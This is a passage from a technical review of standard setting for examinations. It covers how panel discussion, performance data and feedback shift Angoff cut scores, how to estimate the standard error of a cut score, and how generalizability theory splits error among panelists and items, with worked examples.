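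Few of the physicians copied the false figures, but most seem to have moved some way towards them. Peabody concluded that most ignored the figures almost entirely. The average correlation between a physician's ratings and the false figures rose from −0.10 to 0.21, which Peabody attributes to six physicians whose final correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.94. For the overall average to reach 0.21, however, the other 40 must have averaged about 0.12, which is still above the group's starting average. The correlation rose by at least 0.1 for 36 of the 46 physicians. The average rating did not change significantly, so the shift would not have been visible from the cut score alone.

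The physicians changed their ratings more on questions they had answered wrongly (by 6.7 points on average, compared with 5.5 on the others), which suggests that they relied more on the feedback when they were less sure of themselves. They may have resisted the false figures better than the panelists in Clauser and colleagues' 2009 studies because many of the figures were absurd, starting with the first item. Peabody could not test this because there was no control group that saw correct data.

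Accurate performance data can change many ratings while barely changing the cut score. Prenner, McGaghie and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Trainee Performance Data on Standard-Setting Judgments*, asked 12 physicians to set a standard for a 35-item examination on heart monitoring. The physicians pictured a trainee who was well prepared to practise safely, instead of a borderline one. They rated the items before and after seeing how trainees had performed in a pilot test. About a fifth of the 420 ratings changed, but the cut score rose only from 86.2 to 86.9 percent, and the pass mark stayed at 31 items. The changes largely cancelled out because ratings moved towards the data in both directions. On average, 97.5 percent of trainees had correctly answered the four items whose ratings rose most, compared with 49.5 percent for the four whose ratings fell most.

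The standard deviation of the 12 panelists' cut scores fell from 4.5 to 3.9 percentage points. Nearly all of this drop came from the most lenient panelist, whose cut score rose from 77.7 to 82.1 percent. Among the other 11, the standard deviation was 3.8 in both rounds. On a small panel, a change by one outlier can look like general convergence.

### Discussion, and feedback on a panelist's own ratings

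Two studies by Brian Clauser and colleagues, from 2002 and 2009, looked at discussion separately from performance data. As Peabody summarises them, panelists agreed more closely after discussion, but their ratings matched the items' actual difficulty no better than before. The match improved only after they saw the performance data.

These results show that panelists can converge without getting better at judging items, but not that the discussion was useless. Like the consistency coefficient, a correlation with item difficulty is unaffected by how high or low a panelist's ratings are overall. If panelists used the discussion to agree on what a borderline examinee is like, they could have corrected misunderstandings about the standard without improving that correlation.

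Fowell, Fewtrell and McLaughlin (2008), in *Estimating the Minimum Number of Judges Required for Test-centred Standard Setting*, examined whether discussion could reduce the number of judges a panel needs. They analysed written examinations at the Liverpool medical school, where panels used the Angoff method for short-answer papers and the Ebel method for extended-matching ones. The root mean squared error of the cut score ranged from 0.9 to 2.2 percent. A panel needed at least ten judges to keep the error below 2 percent before discussion, but only six after. Adding more questions would not have reduced the error much.

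If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the panel's size, these numbers imply that the standard deviation between panelists fell from about 6.3 points (2 × √10) to about 4.9 (2 × √6). Fowell and colleagues concluded that discussion improves reliability. But a school can safely use six panelists instead of ten only if discussion made their judgments more accurate as well as more similar.

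At the University of Hawaii, Harrison tested feedback that did not compare judges with their colleagues (*The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure*, 2013). Harrison randomly assigned 36 people with teaching experience to two groups of 18, and everyone rated 50 vocabulary items in three rounds. Between rounds, one group received item-by-item feedback, without numbers, on where their ratings were inconsistent with their own idea of a barely proficient examinee. The other group did an unrelated task.

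The group that received feedback became significantly more consistent than the other group, and most of the gain came after the first round. Harrison also used generalizability theory, which splits the variation in judgments into parts due to panelists, items and other features of the exercise. Between the first and third rounds, the unexplained part of the variation fell from 36 to 23 percent. The standard error of the cut score for that set of items fell much less, from 1.49 to 1.38, because a stray rating on one item out of 50 has little effect on a panelist's total. Achieving the same 7 percent reduction by enlarging the panel would take about 17 percent more panelists, or nearly 12 instead of 10. Harrison likewise equates the benefit of the feedback to adding two panelists.

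Harrison (2015) reports in *Non‐numeric Intrajudge Consistency Feedback in an Angoff Procedure* that cut scores became more variable in the group that did not receive the feedback. Panelists who rate the same items again do not necessarily converge, so when an ordinary panel does, the likely cause is something its members saw or heard between rounds. The experiment was small, though, and its panelists rated vocabulary with no real examination at stake.

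### Why convergence is not independent evidence

The simplest way to estimate a standard error from one panel is to divide the standard deviation of the panelists' cut scores by the square root of the number of panelists. For Panelists A, B and C, this gives 0.44 / √3, or 0.25 items. The formula assumes that panelists' errors are independent, which is no longer true once they have reacted to each other's ratings or to the same data.

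Suppose that the standard deviation of 0.44 holds for everyone who might have served, and that each repetition of the exercise draws three of them at random. In the second round, every panelist's cut score moves halfway towards something, which halves the spread. The effect on the real standard error depends on what they move towards:

| What panelists move halfway towards | Spread after round 2 | Calculated standard error | Actual standard error |
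|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run average, by correcting their own errors | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| The average of their own panel | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| The cut score of one dominant colleague | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| A cut score implied by performance data | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.13, if every repetition uses the same data |

The result for panelists who move towards their own panel's average follows from a line of algebra. Write x_j for a panelist's first cut score, x̄ for the panel's average and w for the fraction of the distance that everyone moves. The new cut score is

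y_j = (1 − w)x_j + w·x̄

The average of the new scores is still x̄, whatever the value of w. Each repetition of the exercise therefore ends with the same cut score as it would have without the second round, and the cut scores vary just as much between repetitions. Only the calculated standard error shrinks, by the factor 1 − w. If everyone moves all the way to x̄, as on some Australian panels that ended with no spread, the calculated standard error is zero.

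Deferring to one colleague makes matters worse. If σ is the first-round standard deviation and n the number of panelists, the cut score then has a variance of

σ² × [(1 − w²)/n + w²]

If two of three panelists move halfway toward the third's judgment, the variance of the panel's mean cut score becomes half of σ², the variance of a single panelist's initial judgment, and the standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.31. The panelists appear to agree more, but the cut score now depends more heavily on one person's opinion.

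When panelists move their judgments towards performance data, the cut score becomes more repeatable, as long as other panels would see the same data. If the data are conditional p-values, though, the panels agree partly because they are copying the existing cut score. And if the data come from an unusual group of examinees, every panel that sees the data will make the same error.

An analyst with only one panel sees just the two middle columns of the table. In Liverpool, the error for six panelists would have been about 2.6 percent before discussion and just under 2 percent after it. The lower figure is right if the panelists were correcting their own mistakes, but the error is still about 2.6 percent if they were only moving towards one another.

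Using the first-round ratings avoids some of this problem, because panelists have not yet influenced one another. But the first-round spread includes slips and misreadings that panelists may have corrected by the end, so it can overstate the uncertainty of the final cut score. It can also understate that uncertainty if one person dominated the discussion. First-round ratings are also not fully independent. Peabody describes two studies from 2013 in which two groups' initial ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with the items' actual difficulty. The panelists apparently shared some mistaken ideas about difficulty before they received any feedback.

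### Designs that could separate learning from conformity

A study could randomly assign panelists to different second rounds. Some would rate the items again alone, some would see only their colleagues' ratings, some would hear only the reasons for those ratings, and some would see only performance data. If ratings converged as much among panelists who saw only ratings as among those who heard reasons, persuasion would be an unlikely explanation. Most operational exercises treat every panelist the same way, so they cannot provide this comparison.

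Researchers could also adapt the altered-data experiments to peer feedback by showing panelists invented ratings for some items and attributing them to colleagues. If panelists are learning from their colleagues' expertise, implausible ratings should sway them less than sensible ones. Such a study would have to use a test that nobody's career depends on.

Another approach is to ask for private judgments after the discussion. *Effect of Group Performance on Subsequent Individual Performance*, published in *Psychological Science*, describes an experiment in which groups discussed one set of judgments and reached a consensus. When the members later judged a related but different set on their own, their strategies still resembled one another's. Evidently the discussion had influenced how they judged, and they were not just agreeing to avoid conflict in front of colleagues. But they could have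 adopted a shared mistake, so a lasting change is not enough to establish learning.

Accuracy is easier to check on questions with known answers. *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions* reports an experiment in which 324 undergraduates worked on four estimation problems. Groups of 3, 7 or 11 made estimates over three trials, and members gave one another feedback either face to face or in writing. Averages of estimates from people who had not interacted were somewhat more accurate than the estimates from either kind of group. This is a reason to keep the first-round ratings and not to assume that later ones are better, although the participants were undergraduates guessing at quantities, not experts setting a standard. Angoff ratings of single items can also be checked against known answers, but the cut score itself cannot.

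The most useful comparison for the standard error is between panels that have no contact. If discussion corrects errors, separate panels should finish closer together than they started, but if it only makes panelists conform, each panel will settle on its own cut score. In the 2002 study, discussion improved agreement within groups but not between them. The two panels that Ho and colleagues studied were 16 points apart after three rounds of ratings, with feedback and a discussion before the last round.

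## The standard error computed from one panel

Tannenbaum (2011) explains in *Setting Standards on The Praxis Series™ Tests* that analysts can only approximate the reliability of a cut score from a single panel. Checking whether the usual one-line calculation gives the right answer requires years of data or several panels.

### The formula and its assumptions

Suppose that n panelists arrive at cut scores x_1 to x_n. Treat each as an independent draw from a population of possible panelists, whose cut scores have a variance of σ². The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of the n cut scores has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

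variance of x̄ = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

Nobody knows σ, so the analyst substitutes s, the standard deviation of the panelists' cut scores:

s = √[Σ(x_j − x̄)² / (n − 1)]

standard error = s / √n

The Council of Europe's 2009 manual on language examinations describes x̄ as an estimate of the average cut score that the whole population of qualified experts would give, so someone has to define that population. For tests of military job performance, Jaeger and Keller-McNulty (1991), in *Procedures for Eliciting and Using Judgments of the Value of Observed Behaviors*, considered instructors at service schools and supervisors in active units. A standard error from a panel of instructors estimates how much the cut score would vary across panels of instructors, but supervisors might set a different standard.

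Organisers rarely choose panelists at random. For the Educational Testing Service (ETS) *Multistate Standard-Setting Technical Report for the Praxis® Special Education* (2023), which covers a licensing test for American teachers, education agencies in 14 states recommended the 29 panelists. ETS acknowledges in its technical notes that panelists are seldom sampled at random and that only first-round judgments may count as independent. It concludes that the standard error formula probably understates the uncertainty.

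Even first-round judgments may not be fully independent. Before rating any items, the Praxis panelists had discussed the test and agreed on a written description of a just-qualified candidate. If that description was too demanding, everyone's ratings would tend to be too high, and the spread between panelists would not reveal it. Ricker (2006) raises this problem of shared training in *Setting Cut-Scores*, but also gives the counterargument that organisers can reduce the dependence created by discussion if they ask panelists to make their later decisions alone. Working alone may not be enough, since most of the physicians in Peabody's study moved towards the same false figures even though they never met.

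The formula accounts only for error from the choice of panelists. The items, the method and the facilitator are the same for the whole panel, so their effects do not show up in s. *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments* contrasts this classical approach with generalizability theory, which is more elaborate and can separate several sources of error.

With the bookmark method, s is usually in units of ability and needs converting into marks. In the Council of Europe's example of a 50-item test, an interval of 0.2 units covers 0.7 marks near the bottom of the scale and 2.7 near the middle.

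### An example with eight panelists

In an invented example, eight panelists judge a 100-item test and set cut scores of 62, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73, 76 and 82. Their average is 71. The squared differences from the average add up to 266, so the standard deviation s is √(266 / 7), or 6.16, and the standard error is 6.16 / √8, or 2.18 marks.

Since s comes from only eight people, a 95 percent interval should use Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal curve. The multiplier is then 2.365 instead of 1.96, and the interval is 71 ± 5.2, or 65.8 to 76.2, compared with 66.7 to 75.3 from the normal curve. The standard error is itself a rough estimate, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.4 to 4.4 marks if panelists' cut scores follow a normal curve.

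Some programs use the median, which here is 70.5, because it is less affected by extreme opinions. If the strictest panelist had chosen 98 instead of 82, the average would have risen to 73 and the median would not have changed. However, the median has a larger standard error. Kaftandjieva (2010), in *Methods for Setting Cut Scores in Criterion-referenced Achievement Tests*, cites Jaeger's figure of about 25 percent larger, which would make the standard error 2.7 marks here. That figure is for large samples from a normal distribution. For eight panelists the increase is about 16 percent, which gives 2.5 marks.

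A single panelist can also have a large effect on s. On the first Praxis panel, 14 of the 15 final cut scores lay between 54.8 and 68.6 out of 110, and the other was 45.9. Without that panelist, the average would rise from 60.6 to 61.7 and the standard error would fall from 1.50 to about 1.15. ETS's outlier test flagged the low cut score, but ETS recommended keeping it because the facilitators believed the panelist had followed the process. The Council of Europe likewise accepts removal only with evidence of a problem, such as a misunderstanding of the instructions. Without such a restriction, organisers could make a cut score look more precise by removing panelists who disagreed with the rest.

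Kaftandjieva recalculated the cut scores for three language tests, with panels of 7, 10 and 13, leaving out one panelist at a time. The results barely changed, and she concluded that repeating the procedure with other panelists would give similar cut scores. But leaving out one person cannot change an average much. In the eight-panelist example, dropping even the strictest panelist lowers the average by only 1.6 marks. Scaling up these small changes to estimate the standard error of an average gives s / √n again.

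### Five years of cut scores in New South Wales

MacCann and Stanley (2004), in *Estimating the Standard Error of the Judging in a modified-Angoff Standards Setting*, compared the formula with how cut scores actually moved in New South Wales, Australia. About 80,000 Year 10 students a year took the School Certificate tests in English and mathematics, each marked out of 100. Five cut scores divided the students into six bands, with Band 6 the highest.

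Six to nine experienced teachers typically set the cut scores for a subject, using the Angoff method in three stages. They first rated the items independently. They then discussed the results and statistics on students' performance, and could revise their ratings. Finally, they read complete scripts from students near the provisional cut scores and could revise again. Organisers did not tell them what percentage of students would fall into each band.

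MacCann and Stanley applied s / √n to the first-stage judgments and averaged the results for 1998 to 2002. For comparison, they calculated how much the panels' final cut scores had varied over the same five years. Because a harder paper ought to have a lower cut score, they first converted every cut score to the 1998 scale by equipercentile equating, which matches marks that have the same percentage of students below them. For example, if 30 percent of students scored below 60 in 2001 and 30 percent scored below 57 in 1998, a 2001 cut score of 60 would become 57.

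This conversion isolates the judging only if each year's students were equally able. MacCann and Stanley thought this was a safe assumption because the tests were compulsory, about 97 percent of students stayed at school from Year 7 to Year 10, and the curriculum had not changed. They also argued that, with so many students, improvement in some schools would probably offset decline in others.

The table gives the standard errors in marks, and the last column is the observed error divided by the predicted error. Each band's cut score is its lowest mark.

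| Subject and band | Predicted by the formula | Observed over five years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Band 6 | 1.55 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| English, Band 5 | 2.23 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| English, Band 4 | 2.06 | 1.60 | 0.78 |
| English, Band 3 | 2.64 | 3.56 | 1.35 |
| English, Band 2 | 2.56 | 3.90 | 1.52 |
| Maths, Band 6 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| Maths, Band 5 | 2.21 | 3.33 | 1.51 |
| Maths, Band 4 | 2.52 | 4.04 | 1.60 |
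| Maths, Band 3 | 2.71 | 4.55 | 1.68 |
| Maths, Band 2 | 2.27 | 2.03 | 0.89 |

MacCann and Stanley had thought the predicted errors might be too large, since discussion and students' scripts should have made the final cut scores more accurate than the first-stage ones. The predictions were too large for the top three English bands, and at Band 5 the prediction was more than twice the observed error. But they were too small for the two lowest English bands and the three middle mathematics bands. In mathematics, the converted cut score for Band 3 ranged from 18.8 to 30.0 marks. MacCann and Stanley suggested that panelists had a much clearer idea of the best students than of those on the edge of Band 3. They judged the overall agreement between predicted and observed errors reasonable for practical purposes, but advised using the formula only as an approximate guide.

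Five years of data provide only a weak test of the formula. Even if the formula were exactly right, the observed error from five panels would fall between about 0.35 and 1.67 times the predicted error in 95 percent of cases, assuming a normal curve. Nine of the ten ratios are within that range, and the ratio for Band 3 in mathematics is just outside it, at 1.68. The data do not refute the formula, but a formula that was wrong by half could have passed the same test. The ten comparisons are also not independent, because each panel set all five cut scores in its subject.

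Much of the excess in mathematics comes from 1998, the year the state began reporting results in bands. That year's panel set the highest converted cut score in every band. Without 1998, the observed errors for Bands 5, 4 and 3 fall to 1.98, 2.92 and 3.62, closer to the predictions. But in English, leaving out 1998 slightly increases the errors for Bands 2 and 3, so first-year problems cannot explain all of the excess.

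Other things may also have moved the cut scores. The state appointed its panelists instead of drawing them at random, so successive panels may have been more or less alike than random ones. The percentage of students in each band became public after every exercise, and panelists who remembered the previous year's figures may have become stricter or more lenient.

MacCann and Stanley also considered the tests' reliability, because changes in it could have moved the converted cut scores even if the panelists were perfectly consistent. When scores on different items are only weakly related, few students do well on all of them, so item standards that each admit the top 5 percent might add up to a total that only 1 percent reach. But Cronbach's alpha stayed between 0.918 and 0.925 in English and between 0.954 and 0.966 in mathematics, so this effect was probably minimal.

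Panelists may also have misjudged how difficult each new paper was. Equating corrects for a paper's actual difficulty but not for such mistakes. If the teachers overestimated students' chances on hard items, as the NAEP panelists did, a harder paper would have raised the converted cut score. This variation between papers would add to the observed errors but not to the predicted ones, which come from panelists who all rated the same paper.

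### Panels that end in complete agreement

MacCann and Stanley used first-stage judgments because discussion makes the formula invalid. By the third stage, the School Certificate panelists' cut scores were much closer together. In some courses for the Higher School Certificate, the state's Year 12 award, every panelist ended with the same cut scores. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if any other panel would have chosen the same cut scores.

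MacCann and Stanley called estimates from these later stages "virtually meaningless". They thought the only valid way to account for discussion was to have several independent teams go through all three stages, which would cost too much to do regularly. For routine use, they suggested wider intervals, such as 99 percent instead of 95, and waiting a few years before concluding that students' achievement had changed. In the eight-panelist example, the 99 percent interval runs from 63.4 to 78.6.

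The formula is still used with later-round judgments. ETS's main results for the two Praxis panels are standard errors of 1.50 and 1.65 marks, calculated from judgments made after discussion. The first-round figures, given in an appendix, are 1.90 and 2.37.

### How large a standard error is acceptable

Most published limits compare the standard error of the cut score (SE) with the standard error of measurement (SEM). A candidate can end up on the wrong side of the line because of an error in either the candidate's score or the cut score. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up:

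total error = √(SEM² + SE²)

As Kaftandjieva explains, an SE equal to the SEM makes the total error 41 percent larger than it would be with a perfectly precise cut score. An SE of half the SEM adds 12 percent, a third adds 5 percent and a quarter adds 3 percent.

The Council of Europe reports general agreement that the SE must not exceed the SEM. It adds that Cohen, Kane and Crooks (1999) require the SE to be at most half the SEM and that Jaeger (1991) requires at most a quarter. Kaftandjieva writes instead that Jaeger "recommends" a quarter and that Cohen and colleagues "suggest" a half. She considers Jaeger's limit very hard to meet with fewer than 20 panelists and proposes a third as a compromise.

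Jaeger and Keller-McNulty start from the individual candidate instead. They write that the standard error would ideally be less than half a mark, so that a panel's cut score would differ from the population's average by more than one mark at most about 5 percent of the time. They recognise that this could take too many panelists and offer the comparison with the SEM as an alternative. They report that in two studies of the National Teacher Examinations, panels of 20 to 30 had standard errors closer to a tenth of the SEM than to half of it.

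Other limits do not depend on the SEM. The Council of Europe cites advice from Norcini and colleagues (1987) that the standard error should be no more than two items per hundred. Tannenbaum cites a limit of 2.5 from Sireci and colleagues (2009) and applies it to standard errors calculated from pairs of panels. If the standard error is below this limit, other panels can be expected to recommend comparable cut scores.

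The choice of limit makes a great difference to the number of panelists required. In the eight-panelist example, the method ETS uses to calculate the SEM gives √(71 × 29 / 99), or 4.56 marks, at the cut score. If s stayed at 6.16 and panelists' errors were independent, the limits would require the following panels:

| Limit on the standard error | Marks | Panelists needed |
|---|---|---|
| The SEM | 4.56 | 2 |
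| Half the SEM | 2.28 | 8 |
| Two items in a hundred | 2.00 | 10 |
| A third of the SEM | 1.52 | 17 |
| A quarter of the SEM | 1.14 | 30 |
| Less than half a mark | 0.50 | 153 |

Limits based on the SEM have two weaknesses. They allow a larger error in the cut score when the test is less accurate, and they treat measurement error and error in the cut score as interchangeable, although only an error in the cut score shifts the pass rate. In the earlier licensing example, Jaeger's limit would allow a standard error of 0.75 marks, and moving the cut score by that much would change the pass rate from 69 percent to about 72 or 66.

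The SEM also varies along the scale, decreasing from the middle towards either end. A limit of half the SEM is therefore stricter for very high or very low cut scores, as the Council of Europe points out. On the 110-mark Praxis test, ETS's method gives an SEM of 5.2 marks at a cut score of 62 and 3.0 at 100, so the permitted standard error would fall from 2.6 to 1.5.

None of these limits corrects a standard error that is too small because panelists influenced one another. The Higher School Certificate panels that ended in complete agreement would satisfy all of them. On the Praxis test, both panels' standard errors are more than a third of the SEM in the first round and less than a third in the second. The second panel's first-round standard error, 2.37 marks, also exceeds the limit of two items in a hundred, which is 2.2 marks on this test.

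## Splitting the error among panelists, items and panels

The one-line formula uses only each panelist's total, not the item ratings that make it up. Those ratings can help show whether totals differ because some panelists are stricter on every item or because each has an unusual view of particular items. Adding panelists averages out both kinds of difference, but adding items averages out only disagreements about single items. Generalizability theory provides a way to estimate these parts of the error separately and project how large each would be with a different number of panelists or items.

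*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the method with an invented essay test. The analyst first lists the facets, which are features of the exercise that could have been different, such as the essay prompts and the raters who mark the answers. A first study then estimates the variance components, which are the amounts each facet contributes to the variation in single scores. The analyst divides each component by the planned number of prompts, raters or both to get the error in an average score.

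The analyst also has to decide which facets would change if the exercise were repeated. In Brennan's example, a student's average over three prompts and two raters has an error variance of 0.12 if a repetition would use new prompts and new raters, but only 0.05 if it would keep the same prompts. An analyst who uses the smaller figure can't draw conclusions about other prompts. If every facet stayed the same, the error would be zero by definition, even though no real procedure is that precise.

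### When every panelist rates every item

In the simplest standard-setting design, every panelist rates every item. The model behind the intraclass correlation treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, an item effect, a panelist effect and a remainder. The item effects have variance σ_i², the panelist effects σ_p² and the remainders σ_pi². The remainder includes both the interaction between panelist and item, as when one panelist finds an item harder than colleagues do, and slips of attention. An analyst can't separate the two if each panelist rates each item only once.

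The cut score, as a proportion of the marks, is the average of all the ratings. With n_p panelists and n_i items, it averages over n_p panelist effects, n_i item effects and n_p × n_i remainders. The average of n independent effects has 1/n of the variance of a single effect, so

error variance = σ_p²/n_p + σ_i²/n_i + σ_pi²/(n_p × n_i)

and its square root is the standard error of the cut score. Panelists A, B and C from the five-item example are enough to show how to estimate the components:

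1. The panelists' average ratings are 0.68, 0.52 and 0.66, with a variance of 0.0076. Multiplying by the five items gives a mean square of 0.038.
2. The items' average ratings run from 0.33 to 0.88, with a variance of 0.04575. Multiplying by the three panelists gives 0.13725.
3. Taking the overall average, the item effect and the panelist effect away from each rating leaves 15 remainders, whose squares add up to 0.014. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) gives σ_pi² = 0.00175.
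4. The first two mean squares also contain some of this remainder, so the analyst subtracts it: σ_p² = (0.038 − 0.00175) / 5 = 0.00725, and σ_i² = (0.13725 − 0.00175) / 3 = 0.0452.

Without the item term, the error variance is 0.00725/3 + 0.00175/15 = 0.00253. Its square root is 0.050 per item, or 0.25 items on the whole test, which equals s/√n for the same panel. The two match because a panelist's average over the items has a variance of σ_p² + σ_pi²/n_i around the panel's long-run average, and dividing that variance by n_p gives the panelist and interaction terms. The s/√n formula therefore gives the standard error from generalizability theory with the items held fixed.

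Adding the item term, 0.0452/5, raises the standard error from 0.25 to 0.54 items. The formula s/√n cannot include this term because all three panelists rated the same items.

### A real panel, and projections to other sizes

The ten faculty members in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* each rated all 120 items of an examination at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. They worked independently and did not discuss the items. The paper gives each component as a share of the variance in single ratings. Together with the panelists' average ratings, these shares imply the following components, in squared percentage points:

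| Source | Component | Share of variance in single ratings | Divided by | Contribution to error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelists | 52.7 | 16.4% | 10 | 5.27 |
| Items | 59.0 | 18.4% | 120 | 0.49 |
| Interaction and remainder | 209.5 | 65.2% | 1,200 | 0.17 |

Interaction and noise make up nearly two thirds of the variation in single ratings but only 3 percent of the error in the cut score, because they average out over 1,200 ratings. Differences in strictness among panelists account for 89 percent of the error, because the panelists' own cut scores ranged from 59 to 81 percent and there are only ten to average.

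The total error variance of about 5.9 gives a standard error of 2.44 percentage points. The paper reports 2.33, again equal to s/√n (7.38/√10), because its formula leaves out the item term. Medical schools can now run this kind of analysis with web-based software, such as the tool in *Rapid reliability assessment of Angoff standard setting* (Tavakol, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), but users still have to check whether the reported error includes the item term.

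The table below shows standard errors projected from the same components for other panels and tests. The first figure is for a repetition with new panelists and new items, and the figure in brackets is for one with new panelists and the same items.

| Panelists | 30 items | 120 items | 360 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.73 (3.46) | 3.37 (3.30) | 3.29 (3.26) |
| 10 | 2.82 (2.44) | 2.44 (2.33) | 2.34 (2.31) |
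| 20 | 2.23 (1.73) | 1.79 (1.65) | 1.68 (1.63) |
| 40 | 1.86 (1.22) | 1.36 (1.17) | 1.22 (1.15) |

With ten panelists, tripling the test from 120 to 360 items would lower the standard error by only a tenth of a point, while doubling the panel would lower it by more than six tenths. Items matter more on a 30-item test, where even an unlimited number of panelists would leave a standard error of 1.4 points. In Brennan's essay example, prompts contribute much more error than raters, so adding prompts would help more than adding raters.

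These projections are imprecise because the panelist component comes from only ten people. If cut scores follow a normal curve, the 95 percent interval for the reported error of 2.33 runs from about 1.6 to 4.3. The projections also assume that the extra panelists would come from the same population and work in the same way, but a panel of 40 might need to include teachers who know the course less well, or might run its discussions differently.

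In the paper's own projection, the generalizability coefficient rises from 0.53 with four panelists to 0.85 with twenty. This coefficient is the consistency version of the intraclass correlation for the panel's average ratings, so it ignores differences in strictness among panelists. The paper also reports a dependability coefficient, which corresponds to absolute agreement, of 0.69 for the ten faculty members. Neither coefficient gives the error of the cut score in percentage points.

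### How much of the item variance is error

Analysts disagree about whether to count σ_i²/n_i as error. The argument for leaving it out is that items differ in difficulty, so competent panelists should rate them differently, and a harder version of a test should have a lower cut score. But if panelists misjudge the items, different items would bring different misjudgments, and the standard itself would shift for no good reason.

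In *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019) treat item variance as error only to the extent that the average ratings depart from the items' actual difficulty. They estimated the share that counts as error twice, once using the ratings as probabilities and once after converting them to the ability scale of a statistical model of the test. The results differed somewhat, but on both scales some of the item variance counted as error, and they concluded that analysts should not simply ignore it.

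Converting ratings to the ability scale helps because it accounts for item difficulty before the analysis begins. If a panelist judged every item correctly, the ratings would all imply the same borderline ability, so any variation between items on this scale would be a sign of misjudgment. Misjudgments of very easy and very hard items also count for more on the ability scale, which is one reason the two analyses might disagree. In the Rasch model, for example, a rating of 0.90 where 0.95 is correct lowers the implied ability by 0.75 units, while a rating of 0.50 where 0.55 is correct lowers it by only 0.20.

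Some algebra makes the question more precise. Write a_i for the panel's average rating of item i, and t_i for a borderline examinee's actual chance of answering it correctly. The cut score for a test is too high by the average of a_i − t_i over its items. If each new test draws its items at random from a large pool, the part of the error variance due to items is

variance of (a_i − t_i) / n_i

The item component measures the variance of a_i alone, and the two can be far apart. Suppose that borderline examinees' chances have a standard deviation of 0.20 across the pool and that each test has 100 items. The standard errors below are in percentage points:

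| How the panel rates the items | Standard error from σ_i² | Actual standard error due to items |
|---|---|---|
| Every item exactly right | 2.0 | 0 |
| Every item 0.05 too high | 2.0 | 0 |
| Every item a quarter of the way towards the average | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| As varied as the correct values but unrelated to them | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Every item the same | 0 | 2.0 |

A panel that rates every item 0.60 has no item variance, but it sets too high a standard on hard tests and too low a standard on easy ones. So the error due to items can be larger than the item term. A panel that rates every item 0.05 too high has the same bias on every test, and no standard error includes bias.

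In the 2026 study, the five language models had a larger item component than the faculty members, about 126 against 59, because their estimates differed more between easy and hard items. Their panelist component was much smaller, about 7 against 53. Counting all the item variance as error raises the models' standard error from 1.28 to 1.64 points and the faculty's only from 2.33 to 2.44. But the models' estimates also correlated better with the items' actual difficulty, so this method penalises them for distinguishing easy from hard items more accurately.

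One way to divide the item variance is to treat the squared correlation between ratings and difficulty as the share that difficulty explains, and the rest as error. With correlations of 0.55 for the models and 0.44 for the faculty, about 70 percent and 81 percent of the item variance would count as error, and the standard errors would be 1.54 and 2.42. This division is rough because the difficulties came from 73 students of all abilities, not from borderline ones, and because a correlation does not detect ratings that all sit too close to the middle. How the analyst treats item variance hardly matters for the faculty panel, because the panelists' differences in strictness outweigh everything else. It matters more for short tests and for panels whose members are about equally strict.

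### Rating only some of the items

Comparing cut scores from matched sets of items is a more direct check. In *Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts*, Park, Yim and colleagues (2020) had 15 medical professors rate all 360 items of the 2017 Korean Medical Licensing Examination. The researchers divided the items into four sets of 90, matched on content, difficulty and how well each item separated strong candidates from weak ones. The sets gave Angoff cut scores of 62.5, 63.1, 64.3 and 64.2 percent, compared with 63.5 percent for the whole examination.

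The sets were about equally hard, so most of the difference between their cut scores must come from ratings that did not fit the items. The four scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9, which implies a standard error of about 0.4 points for all 360 items. The spread between panelists contributes more error. Park (2022), in *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute*, reanalysed the same ratings and reported a standard deviation between panelists of 5.5 points, which gives a standard error of 1.43. Adding the error due to items raises the standard error to only about 1.5. Park and colleagues matched the sets using just three bands of difficulty, so the match was not exact, and four sets are too few for a dependable estimate.

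Park and colleagues mainly wanted to save work, and they concluded that rating 90 of the 360 items would give a similar cut score. They cite a generalizability analysis by Kannan, Sgammato and colleagues (2015), *Evaluating the Consistency of Angoff-Based Cut Scores Using Subsets of Items*, as showing that a panel needs to rate at least 40 to 50 items for a reliability of 0.80 to 0.90. The faculty panel's components fit that advice. If the ten faculty members had rated 45 items instead of 120, their standard error would have risen from 2.44 to 2.65 points and their work would have fallen by more than 60 percent.

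If panelists rate only part of the item set, that part must be representative. In the 1992 NAEP exercise, hard items always gave a higher cut score than easy ones, so a badly balanced set could shift the result by much more than the formula predicts. Some of the Korean panelists feared legal challenges to an examination with items that nobody had rated. Support among the panelists for rating only part of the item set fell from 71 percent before the first workshop to 40 percent after the second, then rose to 50 percent after they saw the results.

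Another way to save work is to give each panelist different items. If each of the ten faculty members had rated a separate dozen of the 120 items, the error variance would have been

σ_p²/10 + (σ_i² + σ_pi²)/120

and the standard error would have been 2.74 points, only 0.3 higher for a tenth of the work. Alternatively, 100 panelists with a dozen items each, ten of them to every item, could have produced the same 1,200 ratings and lowered the standard error to about 1.1 points. Strictness is the largest source of error here, so it is more efficient to collect a few ratings from many people than many ratings from a few.

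Splitting up the items also has drawbacks. When only one panelist reads and rates an item, the panel cannot discuss it, and the analyst cannot separate the item's difficulty from that panelist's reaction to it. Brennan therefore recommends having every panelist rate every item in the study that estimates the components. The analyst can then project the results to many other designs.

### Nedelsky ratings, later rounds and bookmarks

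Researchers can also use generalizability theory to compare standard-setting methods. Brennan and Lockwood (1980), in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, used it to estimate how much cut scores from each method would vary. They concluded that the differences between the methods might matter more than their apparent similarities. They were particularly concerned that the Nedelsky method allows only a few probabilities, and thought this could be a reason to seriously question its use in some settings.

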